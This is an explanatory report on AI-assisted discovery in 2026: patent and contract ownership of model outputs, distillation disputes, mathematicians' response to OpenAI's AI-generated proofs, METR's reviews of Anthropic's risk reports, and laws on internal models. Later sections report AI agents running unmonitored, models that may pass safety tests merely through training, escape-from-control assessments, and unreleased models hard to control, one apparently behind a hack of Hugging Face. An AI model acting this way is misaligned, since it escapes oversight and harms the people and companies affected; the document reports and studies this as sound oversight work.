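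If no person conceived the molecule, nobody can validly patent it. The company could still patent something its staff did conceive, such as an improved version or a new way to manufacture it. It could also keep the molecule secret, but that rarely works for a medicine, because competitors can buy the drug and analyse it. American drug law generally protects a new small-molecule drug from generic competition for five years after approval, however the company found it. That is much shorter than the protection a good patent offers.

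Nixon Peabody warns that using public AI tools during research can endanger trade secrets and leaves records that an opponent can demand in court. The chemist's prompts could therefore become evidence for or against her claim that she conceived the molecule. IPWatchdog recommends keeping a record of the candidates the inventor rejected and why, since this is the best evidence that a person understood the choice. A large company has a legal department to organise this, but an independent inventor may not know that the records matter.

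The same law limits model owners. OpenAI obtained most of its October mathematics results with a single prompt each. If a model owner found thousands of molecules that way, it would struggle to patent them, because no employee would have conceived them. It could still keep them secret and develop the best ones itself.

### Who owns the answers

The large developers' standard contracts give customers whatever rights there are in a model's output. OpenAI's business terms from August 2026 give the customer ownership of all output and transfer OpenAI's own rights, "if any", according to a copy on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's commercial terms do the same, provided the customer complies with the rest of the agreement. Google instead agrees not to claim ownership of what its Gemini models generate.

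The words "if any" matter because a contract can transfer only rights that already exist. The chemist's company doesn't get a patent just because OpenAI says the company owns the molecule. Owning an output also doesn't stop another customer from asking the same question and getting the same molecule. If both customers qualify as inventors, the first to file usually gets the patent.

Individuals get less protection than businesses against developers using their content. OpenAI's consumer terms, in force since January 2026, also transfer its rights in outputs to the user, but ConductAtlas notes that they let the company use prompts and outputs to improve its services. Anthropic's commercial terms, by contrast, forbid it to train models on customers' content. An amateur inventor with a personal subscription may therefore be giving the developer useful information about an unsolved problem.

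### Bans on building competing models

Customers own their outputs, but OpenAI's services agreement forbids them to use those outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, apart from a "Permitted Exception". The OpenAI (2023) business terms made exceptions for customising OpenAI's own models and for training models that sort or classify data, as long as the customer didn't distribute them. Under those terms, the chemist's company could have trained a private model to classify molecules as promising or unpromising, but not sold it. Google's ban also concerns models.

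Anthropic's ban is broader. According to ConductAtlas's record of the clause, customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same wording. Read literally, the clause covers ordinary software as well as AI models, and it covers more each time Anthropic enters a new business. A company that uses Claude to write protein-design software might comply with the terms one year and, without changing anything, break them the next.

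The bans on competing models are aimed mainly at distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce such answers. Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters (2026) reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason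 Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, but a customer who agreed not to build a competing model breaks that contract by building one. Developers have few other legal remedies. American courts require a human author for copyright, much as they require a human inventor for patents, so a developer probably doesn't own the text its model writes. A contract also binds only those who agree to it, so it may not cover someone who gets the outputs from a third party.

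The dispute affects researchers on neither side because Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. If the US government is right about distillation, stopping it would leave open-weight models further behind and make outside scientists more dependent on American companies. If distillation continues, developers will find it harder to recover the cost of training and will have another reason to keep their best models internal.

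### A share of the discovery

AI companies could also ask for part of what their customers earn from a discovery. In January, OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." According to The Information, she suggested at Davos that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered".

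Many people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of ordinary users' inventions. Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this and said that any future deal would be a separate agreement with a large organisation (The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*). In February, chief executive Sam Altman said that under such a deal, OpenAI might pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" from the discoveries (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had no such partnerships, and none has become public since.

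Other companies have made or considered similar deals. The Information, quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes*, reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs had discussed data licensing or partnerships with young biotech companies. Older AI drug companies such as Recursion already have contracts that pay them large sums if a drug succeeds, though few if any of the drugs have succeeded. These drug companies do much of the research themselves, so their contracts are closer to ordinary research partnerships than to a charge for renting a model.

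Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, predicts that the proposal will fail, and the costs support his prediction. If a successful drug earned $1 billion a year for ten years, a 1% royalty would be worth $100 million, or $10 million per candidate if one in ten succeeds, before allowing for the long wait. Designing and testing a batch of proteins costs thousands of dollars. No sensible company would give up $10 million to save that much, especially when several developers offer similar models. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite an estimate that a new drug costs about $2.6 billion to bring to market. Most of that cost comes long after the model has suggested a molecule.

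A royalty would make more sense if a developer had an internal model that no competitor could match, or if a project needed hundreds of millions of dollars of compute. Altman was referring to large projects when he said OpenAI might "consider ourselves an investor" in some of them (UNN). A developer can also enter the drug business directly. In October, OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose AI agents help drug companies manage development (Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*).

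### Who has the advantage

Law and contracts currently favour the user over the AI company on who owns an invention. The company can't claim an invention just because its model produced it, and its standard terms transfer any rights it might have to the user. Similarly, a nineteenth-century workshop owner didn't gain rights to an invention just by renting the inventor the space.

A model's owner has the advantage over its customers on access, and patent offices have no say in the terms. According to ConductAtlas's summary of its commercial terms, Anthropic can suspend a customer for a security or compliance problem without liability, and can change its prices with 30 days' notice. A customer halfway through a project may accept worse terms rather than start again with another model.

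A change in contracts could shift ownership of inventions fastest, because an AI developer can rewrite its terms without waiting for a court or legislature. Developers are unlikely to demand a share of ordinary customers' inventions while those customers can easily switch to a competitor. If one company's AI became far better than its competitors', researchers might have to accept such a demand.

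New laws could also favour owners. If a country gave the rights in a machine's inventions to the machine's owner, as Thaler wanted, developers could claim inventions that customers made with rented models. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving the rights to the machine's user instead, but a developer running an internal model would then own everything that model invented. The requirement for a human inventor currently prevents both outcomes.

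A strict reading of conception would hurt AI users without giving AI developers any new rights. More inventions would have no valid patent, and companies would have to profit from them through secrecy, faster production or control of clinical trials. Large companies are better at all three than an independent inventor, who usually can't sell an invention without a patent. Courts would also have fewer patents to open up with an order like the one against AT&T in 1956, because companies would keep more of their inventions secret.

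## Outside checks on research done with unreleased models

A company that gets a result from an internal model usually doesn't have to explain how, so outsiders can check only what it decides to publish. In autumn 2026, mathematicians tried to persuade AI companies to publish more, and more carefully. People who review the safety of AI models had a harder task because much of the evidence they needed was secret.

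### The mathematicians' advisory group

OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28. Less than four weeks later, the model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead and invite others to join.

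AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Members take no payment and publish their recommendations. They will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but the companies can ignore the advice.

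Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that members signed nothing restricting what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. He thinks OpenAI was responding to an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed. Mathematicians had complained about badly presented results on company websites, so he felt they could hardly refuse to advise a company that asked how to do better. He expected the companies to use the group for publicity and acknowledged that nine people can't represent the whole profession.

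Jerome Buzzi, who replied to Hairer's post, doubted that the companies lacked advice. He argued that they could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had cared about them.

### What the group asked for and what OpenAI published

AGMAI issued *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on September 29, a week before OpenAI's largest release. The paper draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. In it, AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, then advises those that continue.

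If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the paper to follow the usual customs of a preprint, a journal submission and talks. Most of the group's recommendations concern papers that nobody understands yet. The table compares these recommendations with the October 6 release, as described by OpenAI and by TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

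| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |
| Cite related ideas and write each proof as a conventional paper | Published 722 papers and promised better citations and explanations in future |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions, and kept looking for alternatives |
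| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Included complete Lean proofs for about 42% of results |
| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Gave estimates of compute and ten summaries of reasoning |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems tried, about 4,000 |
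| Pay for work on understanding the results, with existing non-profits deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI followed some of the advice, so Buzzi was too pessimistic. But it did least on the parts that would have shown outsiders how the model worked. The ten summaries cover fewer than 3% of the 372 problems, and OpenAI did not release the model.

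It is hard to judge a model's ability from its successes without knowing how many problems it attempted. A company could report 372 successes from a model that solved half of 744 problems or from one that solved 9% of 4,000. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI hadn't shared its failure rates or explained how it selected problems. OpenAI had given the total, but a total doesn't show whether the failures were harder than the successes. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes an earlier worry about selection, that companies may prefer problems that show off their models but have limited impact in mathematics.

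Keeping the papers somewhere the company doesn't control also has a practical benefit. OpenAI corrected or withdrew some of its proofs within days, and mathematicians who build on a proof need a permanent record of which version they used and what changed later.

Wilton also objected because he regards open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades to give their field goals, and because he expected that checking and absorbing the proofs in his area would take months. Others were mostly amazed. Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Xiaolei Wu had tried one of the solved problems many times with ChatGPT and guessed that he had failed because he lacked the newest model or enough tokens.

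OpenAI defended its tests by saying they help it develop tools for scientists. A better argument for continuing them is that open problems are one of the few tests of an internal model that outsiders can check, and nobody can have trained the model on the answers. If OpenAI had stopped, people outside the company would have known much less about what its model could do. Letting mathematicians use the model would preserve this benefit and address most of their complaint. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the group's advice, notes that the group also told companies they would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

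### What a proof checker can and can't settle

A short program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. But someone still has to read the statement being proved and confirm that it means what the author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0, so (a − b) + b doesn't always equal a. Since 2 − 3 is 0, (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. An author who forgets this may prove a theorem that sounds right but means something else.

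The advisory group asks for a "challenge file" with each formal proof. The file states the theorem without proving it, so experts can read a short statement instead of a long proof. A program then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

Confirming that an unreleased model's proof is correct does not show mathematicians why the theorem is true or whether the method would work on another problem.

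Few other sciences have even this kind of check. A formal proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, but most scientific results are claims about something outside the paper.

| Result | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| A theorem with a Lean proof | The code, a computer and somebody who can read the statement |
| A protein that binds to a target | The protein's sequence and a laboratory test |
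| A drug that cures a disease | Clinical trials, which take years |
| A better way to train large models | The method and enough chips to try it at full size |
| A claim that an internal model is safe | The model, the developer's records and a reliable test, which may not exist |

For the last two, the developer often owns what the outsider needs. Publishing a longer paper would help only a little.

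### New rules for authors

Mathematicians have also begun to change how they assign credit. In late October, Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. Its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less weight to the first proof of a result, especially if anyone could easily get the argument from an AI tool. Hiring committees would give more credit for explaining proofs, asking good questions and maintaining formal libraries. They would also credit a person's own proof or partial progress even if an AI-generated result overlapped with it.

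The summit calls for formal proof to supplement existing practice. Authors would still have to understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for them, regardless of the results from a proof checker or AI reviewer. On access, the summit calls for lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government, with mathematicians setting the direction, and for keeping some ways of contributing to mathematics that don't depend on AI. It also suggests that departments might let job applicants leave out their future research plans, which shows how unsettled the field has become.

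STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone beyond recommendations and set rules. Its programme committee explained in its new policies for 2027 that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author can submit at most five papers, which the conference makes public under the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

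The video tests whether at least one author understands the paper, which a proof checker can't do. The test is weak because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. But it takes reviewers little effort, and it would keep out papers that name no authors, like OpenAI's October papers. The rules can't help anyone examine the model behind a paper.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, including some that outsiders can't use. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than any model the company had released by mid-July. These reports give outsiders information they could hardly get otherwise. For instance, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an incident in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or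 monitoring.

METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not inspect the company's systems to check whether it was accurate. Anthropic had the right to cut parts of the review or block it, but did neither.

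The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that appeared only in the internal version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public version would conclude.

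Limited ability keeps risk low only temporarily. The review covered models from July, and its conclusion might not hold for the models that solved famous mathematical problems in the autumn.

A company's right to block reviews makes favourable ones hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers write ten reviews, four of them harsh, and the company blocks three of the harsh ones. Readers then see one harsh review out of seven and conclude that reviewers are mostly satisfied. A harsh review that appears anyway is more informative, because the company had a reason to block it.

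From October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis but could still remove non-public information. METR could then disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

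METR published results from this closer access on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from a companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing them. METR learned more under the new arrangement, but readers had to take much of its judgement on trust.

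Cuts weaken some reviews less than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control, and few of the cuts to the report affected its conclusions. Findings on that question reveal less to competitors than details of how a company does research.

Outside review can also change a company's report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make.

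### Independence and authority

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison is badly misleading. A bank can't send its supervisors away, but Anthropic can end the access of METR, an outside evaluator, whenever it likes. METR is also small. It acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Financial auditors must meet stricter independence standards.

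Gyges is right about authority, but goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. METR has published criticism that Anthropic presumably didn't welcome, and it led the company to expect changes to a report. Social ties may still influence how reviewers judge doubtful evidence, and much of the evidence here is doubtful.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies should publish their evidence so that many researchers can debate it and develop better methods. An auditor normally compares a company's claims with an agreed standard, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may also score well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. A more independent reviewer wouldn't solve these problems. A trusted group that sees the evidence in private can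 reach a good judgement, but other scientists can't learn much from a judgement they can't examine.

### Models that companies may never release

Outsiders could soon have even less access. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models.

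Keeping a dangerous model internal stops criminals from renting it, but the model can still do harm itself. Mills says unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

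Under an internal-only policy, outside researchers would never get access to models that they would otherwise get after weeks or months. Mills reports that companies could soften this by offering products for fields such as science and mathematics while keeping the underlying model internal. A chemist could then get an answer from the model, but she could not run it freely to find out when it makes mistakes, and the company would decide which fields got a product.

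### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and explicitly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must:

- publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use and from models that get around oversight,
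- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months,
- report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days,
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for reporting serious dangers.

The public never sees the summaries, and companies can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in 15 minutes.

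The law also leaves companies to write their own frameworks. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Amodei's reply that the company needed flexibility. A leaked bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules.

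The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies less clearly to internal models. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but these duties mainly concern models on the European market. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, and it separately exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. The preamble also excludes a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

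Suppose a developer trains a very large model, uses it for a year to prove theorems and improve its own training methods, and never sells access. California would require a framework, regular summaries and incident reports. The European duties probably wouldn't apply. If the model also wrote much of the code for a product on sale in Europe, a regulator could argue that the duties do apply because this internal use was essential to the product, but the wording of the European rules is open to dispute.

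Both laws are meant to prevent harm. Neither gives an outside scientist the right to run an internal model or see how it reached a result.

### What companies could disclose

Some secrecy is easy to justify. A biologist with bad intentions could use detailed instructions for making a pathogen, and a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. Anthropic's reason for cutting METR's evidence is also somewhat persuasive. If the evidence helped competitors build powerful models sooner, everyone would have less time to learn how to control them. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

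The case for secrecy is much weaker for many of the details that mathematicians requested. A criminal would learn almost nothing from a list of problems the model failed to solve, the reasons for choosing them, and the cost of each attempt. Competitors might learn a little about the model's strengths, but they can already learn this from its published proofs. Companies could disclose these details for most research without releasing the model.

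An outside reviewer needs access to evidence about dangerous abilities and training methods, and must be someone the company can't dismiss. METR has that access now, but companies can dismiss it. The European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models covered by the AI Act to evaluate them. If that power extended to models that companies use only internally, the Commission would have a right to see what Anthropic can now withhold from readers of METR's reports. The Commission would still need staff able to understand the evidence, and most people with those skills work for the companies or, like METR's reviewers, depend on the companies' cooperation.
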